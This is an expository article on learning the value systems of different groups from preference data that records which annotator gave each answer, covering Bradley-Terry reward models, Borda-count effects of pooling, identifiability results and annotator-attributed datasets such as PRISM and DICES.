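# Learning the value systems of different groups from data that record who gave each answer

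## From individual choices to the value systems of a society

Value system learning uses people's choices and judgments to estimate how much they care about values such as safety, cost or fairness. It is part of research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to what people want and value. People in the same society weigh these values differently. A model fitted to everyone's answers produces a single ranking of the options, which may suit some groups well and others badly. If the dataset also records who gave each answer, a learning method can try to recover several value systems, one for each group of people with similar priorities.

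### Comparisons and scores

The data consist of annotations, which are judgments that people, called annotators, record about items. An annotator may label an item, for example by marking an online comment as toxic or harmless. Much of the work on values instead uses comparisons, in which the annotator states which of two options is better or, in some datasets, that they are tied.

To get from comparisons to scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952. It gives every option *i* a score $r_i$ and sets the chance that an annotator prefers *i* to *j* at

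$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The rule treats each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying strength, so an annotator who occasionally picks the weaker option doesn't contradict it.

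A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes in an option and returns its score. Developers fit it by minimising a cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the first option a probability *p* of winning, and *y* records the annotator's answer, the loss on that comparison is

$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the annotator preferred the first option and 0 if the second. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) codes a tie as 0.5, which pulls *p* towards one half. Suppose the model gives the first option a 73% chance. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks that option and 1.31 if not, and fitting adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on generative models, explains that over many comparisons this moves the predicted probabilities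 towards the win rates in the human data. Those win rates are averages over all the annotators who answered.

Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model further so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, objects that most alignment work treats preferences as uniform, when they vary between societies and groups, and even within one person.

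### What separates a value from a preference

A preference ranks one option above another. A passenger who takes the 8:15 train over the 9:40 has shown a preference, which may come from a concern about time, from habit, or from having a friend on board. A value is more general. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, and start from a list of their names. A name like "efficiency" has no definite content until someone applies it to a domain. Its grounding provides that content by scoring how well every option serves the value. For car trips, the paper grounds efficiency in travel time and sustainability in fuel consumption.

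A value system is the ranking of options that follows from how much a person or group cares about each value. It is usually written as value weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores on each value, each multiplied by that value's weight, and options with higher totals rank higher.

So two people can disagree because they give values different weights, or because their groundings differ and they mean different things by the same word. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, illustrate the second case with four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. One gives the private car the top score for tradition, while another, who has always carpooled, gives car sharing the higher score. Changing the weights would not remove that disagreement. Most methods for learning value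 systems assume that people agree on what a value means, or at least that they differ little within one domain. That assumption is fairly safe for travel time but less so for fairness, which some people understand as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work.

A group's value system can also stay implicit. For example, a separate reward model fitted to nurses' comparisons will rank options roughly as nurses do, but it will contain no number for safety or cost. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) object that such rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values. Weights on named values provide that link, and without it nobody can tell from the scores why one option ranked above another.

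Explicit value weights also reduce accuracy. In the 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the choices of 388 Swiss rail passengers. A single reward model with no named values reproduced about 96% of the choices, against 84.5% for three value systems with weights on time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. But that model agreed with the stated meanings of the three values only about half the time or less, roughly what guessing would achieve. The researchers interpret the results as a sign that passengers' reasons are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat explicit weights as a summary that people can inspect, and to be more cautious about treating them as a full account of anyone's motives.

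### Two trains and two groups

Two trains are scored from 0 to 1 on two values, speed and low cost, where higher is better. Train P is fast and expensive, with 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on low cost. Train Q is slow and cheap, with 0.3 on speed and 0.8 on low cost. Everyone agrees on these scores, so the grounding is shared. The first group gives speed a weight of 0.7 and low cost a weight of 0.3. The second gives speed 0.2 and low cost 0.8.

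| Weights (time, cost) | Train P | Train Q | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (0.7, 0.3) | 0.69 | 0.45 | P |
| Second group (0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.70 | Q |
| Average of the two (0.45, 0.55) | 0.515 | 0.575 | Q, slightly |

The averaged weights describe a nearly indifferent passenger, and neither group contains one. A planner who relied on them would recommend Q to everybody. The first group would then travel on a train worth 0.45 by its own values when one worth 0.69 was available. Changing the group sizes doesn't help. If three quarters of the passengers belonged to the first group, P would score about 0.60 on average and Q about 0.51, so the planner would recommend P to everybody and the second group would get the train it values less.

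With these scores, a passenger prefers P to Q exactly when time carries more than half of the weight. One choice between P and Q therefore shows only whether the passenger's weight on time is above or below one half. Estimating it more precisely requires the same passenger's answers to comparisons with other trade-offs between time and money.

The weights also mean little apart from the scores they multiply, so saying that a person finds one value twice as important as another is informative only once the units are fixed. In the car-trip example of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability prefers the motorway, with a total of −5.4 against −5.6, because its advantage on fuel outweighs the lost time. If the unit of time is halved,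 the efficiency scores become −3.6 for the city route and −4.2 for the motorway. With the same weights, the driver now prefers the city route, with a total of −9.2 against −9.6.

The scale of the scores also affects the predicted choices. In the first group, P leads by 0.24, which gives only a 56% chance of choosing P under the Bradley-Terry rule. If passengers in that group nearly always take the fast train, the learned scores have to spread over a wider range than 0 to 1.

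### Why one value system may not be enough

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps for inferring a society's values from behaviour. Identification establishes which values matter in a given context, estimation works out how each person prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the society. The running example is a consultation on COVID-19 rules with citizens, healthcare providers and small businesses. Context matters a good deal here, since someone who generally puts freedom before safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Liscio and colleagues prefer to infer priorities from what people do and the reasons they give, rather than from questionnaires, whose answers tend to be incomplete and hypothetical.

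Work on aggregation has mostly looked for a single consensus. Liscio and colleagues themselves doubt that this always makes sense, because if people cluster around different consensuses, a single one "might not be representative of any individual". The averaged passenger in the train example illustrates this problem. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues add that some members of a society may want to stay out of the consensus, or to reject it once they see it, and that with methods that produce a single output, they can do neither.

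The other extreme is to learn a separate value system for every person. Nobody would then be described by someone else's weights, but the estimates would be poor where people answer few questions, as in the Swiss rail data, where each passenger made nine choices. As a compromise, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a society by one shared grounding, a small set of value systems, and a rule that assigns each person to one of those systems. People with the same value system form a cluster.

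The researchers expect clusters because they think culture shapes people's priorities, so people from the same social group should resemble one another. They cite the World Values Survey for differences between countries. The argument is plausible, but those differences don't establish that clusters exist. Countries can differ on average while priorities within each country vary smoothly, with no gaps between types of people. Clusters would then still be a useful summary, but the choice of cluster for someone near a boundary could be arbitrary.

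Learning several value systems only partly follows the three steps. It starts from a finished list of values, so it skips identification, and it learns the groundings, which the three steps leave out. It then estimates the value systems of groups directly, whereas earlier aggregation methods first obtained each individual's value system and then merged them. A mistake in the list will affect these estimates. For example, if passengers care about quiet carriages but quiet isn't on the list, that preference will distort the weights on comfort or time. Liscio and colleagues consider similar problems with an imaginary participant called Amber, whose estimated priorities seem to differ from society's. The list may omit what she cares about, the method may have misinterpreted her behaviour, the aggregation may be at fault, or Amber may really differ from most people.

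A drawback of a set of value systems is that it doesn't settle decisions that bind everyone. For example, a railway runs one timetable, and choosing it still requires some rule for weighing the groups against each other.

### Three ways of knowing who answered

A dataset has a known source when each annotation includes a group label, a persistent annotator identifier, or the annotator's personal attributes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes much the same distinction in its survey of methods that learn group or personal reward functions.

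If each comparison is labelled with the group of the person who made it, such as nurses or patients, researchers can fit one reward model per group. They can't find out whether the nurses agree among themselves, though, because the data don't record which answers came from the same nurse.

A persistent identifier, which can be an arbitrary number, links all of a person's answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses records that each contain two options and the identity of the annotator who compared them. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit a small number of reward functions that all annotators share, along with each annotator's own weights on those functions. The shared functions needn't correspond to named values. Identifiers also let a method cluster people by their answers alone, without predefined groups.

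Researchers can use personal attributes, such as age or education, to form groups after collecting the data or to check what sort of people ended up in a cluster. In principle, they can also use attributes to make predictions about someone who has not answered anything yet, which identifiers don't allow because a new person's identifier has no answers linked to it.

Researchers disagree about how much annotators' attributes help in practice. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 individual ratings by 2,614 annotators, on tasks such as judging the politeness of emails. The model received the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an identifier for the annotator. For annotators in the training data, attributes improved predictions slightly, identifiers improved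 them much more, and adding attributes to identifiers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, the gains from either were negligible. Attributes mainly helped with annotators who had a unique combination of them, because that combination works as an identifier.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion using richer attributes, including political ideology and sexuality. On hate speech, their model scored 0.725 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model with a separate output for each annotator, and no attributes, scored 0.608. They attribute the gap to a lack of data per annotator, since many supplied only around 20 training labels or fewer. This is a fair warning that identifiers help little without enough answers from each person. But they split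 the data by text rather than by annotator, so most annotators in the test set had also been in the training set. Seven attributes together may identify a person nearly as well as an ID number would, so the result doesn't rule out Orlikowski and colleagues' explanation.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) provides some evidence that people's answers reveal more about them than their demographics do. In its method, a language model reads a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that could explain them. These profiles held more usable information about the raters than demographics did, and clustering raters by profile explained the ratings better than grouping them by the most predictive demographics. Writing a profile requires several answers from the same person, so the dataset needs a persistent identifier for each person.

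Other methods train on data that don't record who gave each answer. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use anonymous comparisons in simulated control tasks to learn a set of shared directions along which preferences vary. To serve a particular user, the system then asks that user a few questions, so it links a person to their answers after training.

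## What knowing the annotator makes it possible to recover

Anonymous comparisons show only the win rate for each pair of options, which is the share of answers that favoured one over the other. Collecting more answers makes that share more precise, but it doesn't show whether a win rate of 60% comes from a sharply divided population or from people who all lean slightly the same way. A record of who gave each answer also shows which answers came from the same person.

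### The ranking that pooled answers produce

A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each option any score. At the best fit, a small change in the score $r_i$ no longer lowers the loss, which means that

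$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\sigma(r_i-r_j)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{j}\left[P(i\succ j)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry rule, and both averages weight each alternative *j* by how often it appears in the data. The right-hand side is the Borda count of option *i*. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. Real reward models only approximate this, because they have limited data and use one set of parameters to score every option.

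*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with three groups of equal size who judge summaries of different lengths. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry rule with its own scores.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
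| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score and the highest Borda count, although no group strongly favours it. Group A prefers long to medium by 3 points and picks it about 95% of the time, while groups B and C each prefer medium by 1 point and pick it about 73% of the time. A preference three times as strong therefore moves the win rate only about twice as far from 50%, so the two mild preferences together slightly outweigh the strong one. Medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. A single model fitted to these win rates would give medium a lead of about 0.013 points, as if annotators hardly cared about length, although two of the three groups care a great deal. Even a lead that small can matter because training a language model against the scores can magnify small gaps, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

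Whether medium is the wrong answer depends on the goal. Shirali and colleagues aim for the highest average score, and medium has the lowest. But Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises that no group strongly objects to, and medium is the only length that every group scores above 0. Someone who has to send everyone the same summary might reasonably choose it.

The Borda count's dependence on which alternatives the annotators happened to see is harder to defend, and unlimited data wouldn't remove it. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group scores three options at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group scores them at 3, 9 and 4. The second option has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda count if the third option makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally. At 4%, the first option overtakes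 it. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the first option beats the third more often than the second does (57% against 52%), so it gains on the second when the third appears more often.

To see how common such reversals are, the researchers estimated scores from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the sampling of alternatives altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change the ranking. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With even sampling, the third answer ranked first, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. These results suggest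 that reversals aren't confined to invented examples, but they rely on a model that converts shares of answers into scores, because survey respondents pick one answer and don't compare pairs.

Pooling can also lead a model to produce outputs that no annotator wanted. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, one of the two, selected at random, chose between two coffees of random temperatures, and the dataset did not record which annotator had answered. A model trained as if all the answers came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee. When a single simulated annotator liked both cold and hot coffee but nothing in between, the same kind of training recovered both preferences. Since this kind of model can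 represent two separate favourites, the lukewarm result came from mixing two people's answers.

The researchers found the same pattern with text. They simulated an annotator who favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another who favoured sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models of either annotator did.

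### Why more anonymous answers don't help

Suppose that two thirds of all answers favour option 1 over option 2. Everyone could be choosing option 1 with a chance of two thirds, or half of the people could be choosing it 97% of the time and the other half 37% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, option 1's average lead in score is 0.69 in the first population and 1.41 in the second. Its variance across people is 0 in the first and about 3.8 in the second. Both populations have the same pooled win rate, so that rate is not enough to determine the average lead or its variance. The example adapts a construction from a proof by Shirali and colleagues.

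They also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate, from anonymous comparisons, how much the difference in score between two options varies from person to person. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. An M-estimator gives each data point a penalty that depends on the quantity to be estimated, and picks the value with the lowest total penalty. Least squares, maximum likelihood and the usual training of neural networks all work this way.

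With a great many anonymous comparisons, the only feature of the population that affects the average penalty for a pair of options is the pooled chance of choosing each one. Two populations with the same pooled chances therefore produce the same total penalty for every candidate value, and the estimator returns the same answer for both. If their true variances differ, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. This argument applies to all penalties, so a cleverer one doesn't help.

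A small amount of extra information gets round the problem. It is enough that the dataset contains pairs of answers from the same person, who can stay nameless. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs to predict the chance that one person gives two particular answers. Let $J_1$ be the predicted chance that a person who faces the same comparison twice picks option 1 both times, and $J_2$ the chance that they pick option 1 and then option 2. The sum $J_1+J_2$ is the overall chance of picking option 1. The variance between people is then approximately

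$$V \approx \frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar d)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance in people's chances of choosing option 1. Dividing by the denominator converts this from chances to scores, using the slope of the logistic curve at the average score difference, $\bar d$.

The conversion is rough when people differ a lot. If two equally large groups choose option 1 with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, then $J_1$ is 0.41 and $J_2$ is 0.09, so the numerator is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The average difference in score is 0, where the slope is 0.25, and the formula gives a variance of 2.56. The true variance is about 4.83, nearly twice as much, so the formula would show that the groups differ but badly understate by how much.

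Even so, the estimate helped in a simulation with three groups. The researchers started from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Without correction, the trained model favoured responses in the middle, although responses further out had higher average scores. When training accounted for the estimated variance, the model favoured the higher-scoring responses.

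### Telling stable disagreement from chance and forced ties

Variance in scores is meaningful only if the Bradley-Terry rule, or something like it, describes how people choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, do without scores altogether and look at one question at a time. An annotator may prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference, for instance because the two options seem equally good. Each annotator has a stable leaning *m*, the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B, which lies between −1 and 1. Three numbers then describe the population:

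- $\mu$ is the average leaning.
- $\tau$ is the variance of the leaning between annotators. This is the persistent disagreement, the part that comes from stable differences between people.
- $\alpha$ is the share of occasions on which an annotator has no preference.

Many datasets force annotators to choose. The analysis assumes that an annotator without a preference then tosses a fair coin, so the share of answers for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in that expression, and anonymous answers leave both open within wide limits:

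$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

An even split between answers A and B, for example, fits three different populations. Everyone may have weak preferences that change from one occasion to the next, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference. A 70–30 split gives $\mu=0.4$. Persistent disagreement could then be anything from 0 to 0.84, and annotators could lack a preference on up to 60% of occasions.

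These populations call for different responses. If the disagreement is chance, averaging the answers makes sense. If it is stable, a single average will fail one side or the other. If people have no preference, it may be better to ask a clearer question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a test based only on anonymous forced choices can't reliably separate two populations with the same win rates, because it will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them. The fair coin is also a generous assumption, since the estimate of $\mu$ will be off as well if undecided annotators tend to click the left-hand option.

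Asking the same person the same question twice makes it possible to estimate $\tau$. Code an answer of A as +1 and an answer of B as −1, and call a person's two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Each has an average of *m* for that person. If the answers are otherwise independent, their product averages $m^2$. Averaging over all annotators gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]=\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, while a single answer averages $\mu$. The covariance of the two answers is therefore

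$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\mu^2=\mathrm{Var}(m)=\tau$$

The same result has a simpler form in terms of how often answers differ. The product of two answers is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the chance that they differ is half of 1 minus the average product. For two answers from the same person, the average product is $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$. For answers from two people drawn independently, it is $\mu^2$. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

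$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

So disagreement between people, minus people's disagreement with themselves, equals half the persistent disagreement.

In the earlier example, two equally large groups choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A member of either group who answers twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Two people from the same group also differ with probability 0.18, and two people from different groups with probability 0.82, so two randomly drawn people differ half the time. The gap is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, and the persistent disagreement is 0.64. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.5, two people would still differ half the time, but so would one person's two answers, and the gap would be zero.

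Repeating a question doesn't reveal forced ties, however. Someone who chooses A 90% of the time may misjudge one comparison in ten, or they may prefer A on 80% of occasions, have no preference on the other 20%, and pick A on half of those. Both explanations predict the same answers, no matter how many times the question is repeated. Annotators need a way to report a tie or decline to choose, which makes $\alpha$ directly observable.

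The covariance identity also requires that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, which is hard to ensure with real people. If annotators chose at random the first time, then remembered their choice and repeated it to seem consistent, they would never disagree with themselves, and the formula would give the highest possible persistent disagreement, $\tau=1$, where there is none. Leaving more time between the two questions reduces this risk, but some people will change their minds in the meantime, and the estimate will be too low. A fixed habit, such as always choosing the longer answer, also counts as persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues accept this and don't claim that all persistent disagreement reflects values worth respecting.

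Estimating all three numbers with a guarantee can take a lot of data. To sort one question correctly into chance, stable disagreement or no preference with 95% confidence, when $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each 0.1 from the cut-off, the paper's bounds call for about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 anonymous answers and 1,000 answers with the option to abstain. These bounds cover the worst case. In the paper's simulations, 512 anonymous answers per question plus at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstention option were enough to sort questions reliably, but the cases were clear-cut and the simulated annotators fit the model's assumptions exactly.

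### Repeating a question and linking different ones

A repeated question shows how much people differ on that question. It doesn't show which priorities go together in the same person.

Suppose that passengers choose between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one, and then between a comfortable, expensive seat and a basic, cheap one. On each question, half of the passengers choose the cheap option with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Repeating either question gives a persistent disagreement of 0.64. Several different societies would produce this same result, and distinguishing them requires knowing each passenger's answers to both questions.

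| Who leans towards the cheap option | Passengers who choose cheap twice or expensive twice | Covariance of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same half on both questions | 82% | 0.64 |
| Unrelated halves | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite halves | 18% | −0.64 |

In the top row, one group saves money and the other spends it, and two value systems describe everyone. In the middle row, a passenger's choice of train doesn't help to predict their choice of seat, so there are four combinations of priorities. In the bottom row, one group pays for speed but not comfort, and the other does the reverse. The covariance follows from the same reasoning as before, with the product of one person's leanings on two questions in place of the square of one leaning.

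Even when answers to different questions are linked to the person who gave them, a covariance of zero could mean that people's leanings on the two questions are unrelated or that everyone answered at random. Asking the same people a question twice would distinguish these cases, but in practice most methods rely on assumptions instead. For example, if a passenger's choices follow from fixed weights on speed, comfort and cost, two different questions with a similar trade-off between speed and cost work much like one question asked twice. The joint model of Shirali and colleagues relies on a comparable assumption when it learns from one person's answers to different questions and then predicts how that person would answer the same question twice.

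A persistent identifier supports both kinds of analysis, as long as annotators answer enough questions and repeat a few. A group label shows only how far apart the groups' average leanings are, which may account for only part of the persistent disagreement. The label reveals all of the 0.64 if it happens to match the split between the 0.9 group and the 0.1 group. But if it is unrelated to that split, each labelled group will choose A half the time, and the disagreement inside the groups will look like chance.

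### When anonymous answers are enough

The impossibility results might suggest that nobody can find groups in anonymous comparisons, but under strong assumptions it is possible. The usual assumption is that the population is a mixture of a few groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. If a share $\omega_h$ of the answers comes from group *h*, which scores option *i* at $u_i^{(h)}$, the pooled win rate is

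$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_h \omega_h\,\sigma\!\left(u_i^{(h)}-u_j^{(h)}\right)$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". The main difficulty is identifiability. A mixture is identifiable if only one set of group sizes and scores could have produced its win rates, ignoring the order of the groups.

One binary answer from each person can't always reveal how preferences vary, even with infinitely many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, model each person's score for an option as a weighted sum of its features, with a vector of personal weights β. Suppose half of the people have weights β and the other half have −β. Whatever one half prefers, the other half rejects just as strongly, so every comparison splits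 50–50. The split is the same for every β, and also when nobody cares about any of the features.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. They prove that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons among at least five items. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so group sizes and scores picked at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception.

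Counting the unknowns helps explain why five items can be enough. Only differences in score matter, so each of the two groups has four unknown scores for five items, and the size of one group brings the total to nine unknowns. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten win rates. Four items would give only six win rates for seven unknowns. Counting doesn't prove that the solution is unique, and Zhang and colleagues need tools from algebraic geometry for that.

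The two results are compatible. The mirror-image population, with equal halves and exactly opposite scores, is one of the rare exceptions that "generically" allows for. The two papers also make different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights across people, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two groups that follow the Bradley-Terry rule. This assumption links the win rates of different pairs, which provides information that a single win rate lacks. Saravanan and colleagues assume no connection between questions, so their anonymous data do not contain this information.

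The mirror-image case may also matter less for explicit value systems. Value weights can't be negative, so two groups that share a grounding will both prefer an option that is better on every value, which means they can't be exact opposites. Other mixtures could still be hard to tell apart.

I am wary of relying on generic identifiability in practice. Zhang and colleagues assume that the win rates are known exactly, and don't address how much data or computing a good estimate would take. A population near one of the exceptions is identifiable in principle, but tiny errors in its win rates could lead to very different groups. The assumptions are also hard to check. With five items, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns, which leaves only one spare number for testing whether there really are two groups.

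In the coffee simulation with two annotators, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the iced-coffee drinker from the hot-coffee drinker without identifiers, using a model with the right form and the right number of groups. The same approach failed in their larger experiment with sentences. They consider finding groups without identifiers an open problem, and suggest giving each annotator an ID as one way around it.

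Chidambaram and colleagues instead propose asking each person to pick the best of three options. Suppose that half of the customers score iced, lukewarm and hot coffee at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. Choices between any two of the coffees would split 50–50, as they would if nobody cared about temperature. If all three were offered, about 48% of the customers would pick iced, 48% hot and 5% lukewarm, whereas indifferent customers would pick each about a third of the time. They use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of the weights people place on the options' features. This requires infinitely many people, enough variety in the options, some mild technical conditions, and scores that are weighted sums of known features.

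A choice among three options works because it links two judgments by the same person. Someone who picks iced coffee has ranked it above both lukewarm and hot. Two separate comparisons per annotator can provide a similar link. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons per annotator identify the distribution of types in the population, under mild conditions on how people choose, when one comparison can't.

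Knowing the distribution doesn't show which group a particular annotator belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues estimate this from all of the annotator's answers. For each group, their algorithm multiplies the probabilities that a member would give each of those answers, weights the result by the group's size, and converts it into a probability of membership. Suppose two groups are equally large, and on every question members of the first choose A with probability 0.9 and members of the second with probability 0.1. A single answer of A then gives the annotator a 90% probability of being in the first group. Three answers of A raise this to 99.9%, but two answers of A and one of B leave it at 90%. When the groups' preferences are more similar, sorting people reliably takes many more answers from each person.

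## Datasets that record who gave each answer

Researchers need many answers from each person, and they need several people to answer the same questions so that they can compare those people directly. Both kinds of data are expensive to collect, and most datasets have much more of one than of the other. Datasets also differ in whether annotators gave their own opinions or applied someone else's rules.

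### The main datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. Two people may give different scores to answers they like equally, but the order of each person's ratings still shows which answers that person preferred.

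The Community Alignment dataset has more answers per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes its 233,319 comparisons, collected from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. Annotators picked the best of four answers in each comparison, which links several judgments by the same person, and they explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

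*HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, with up to five rating each response. The original release kept only the three ratings that agreed most and dropped about 10% of the samples because of remaining disagreement. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would therefore be recorded as a unanimous 4. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, report that a later release includes the individual annotations. They also cite an analysis of HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The individual ratings show how divided people were about each response. Tracing the divisions to value systems would also require a consistent identifier for each annotator across responses. Even with one, annotators would be hard to compare because they rarely rated the same sets of responses.

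Three other datasets contain judgments about harmful text. DICES, described in *DICES Dataset* by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), has two parts. In the smaller part, 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers later removed 19 of these raters for poor-quality work. The larger part has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States who each saw only some of them. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 people answer ten questions about each comment they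 saw, such as how insulting or dehumanising it was. The public version of this dataset is smaller, with 7,912 annotators and 39,565 comments according to the *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, July 2026) starts from the answers of 2,000 respondents to a large international values survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The respondents never chose between these responses themselves. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, or 250 per person. A person's 250 comparisons aren't 250 independent pieces of evidence, because the models wrote five at a time from the same group of survey questions, and there were only 41 such groups.

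| Dataset | People | Answers and overlap | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Median of 19 comparisons, on prompts they wrote themselves | Own opinion |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Median of 67 comparisons; 2,582 prompts with at least 10 people each | Own preference |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 in the US | Up to five people per response, with little other overlap | Ratings under written guidelines |
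| DICES, smaller part | 104 in the US after exclusions | All 350 conversations | Answers to fixed safety questions |
| Kumar toxicity data | 17,280 in the US | About 31 ratings on average; five people per comment | Own view of what is toxic |
| Kennedy hate-speech data | 11,143 in the US | 26 comments, six of them from a shared set | Ratings on ten fixed questions |
| PLURAL | 2,000 in 20 countries | About 250 comparisons written by language models | Own answers to a survey |

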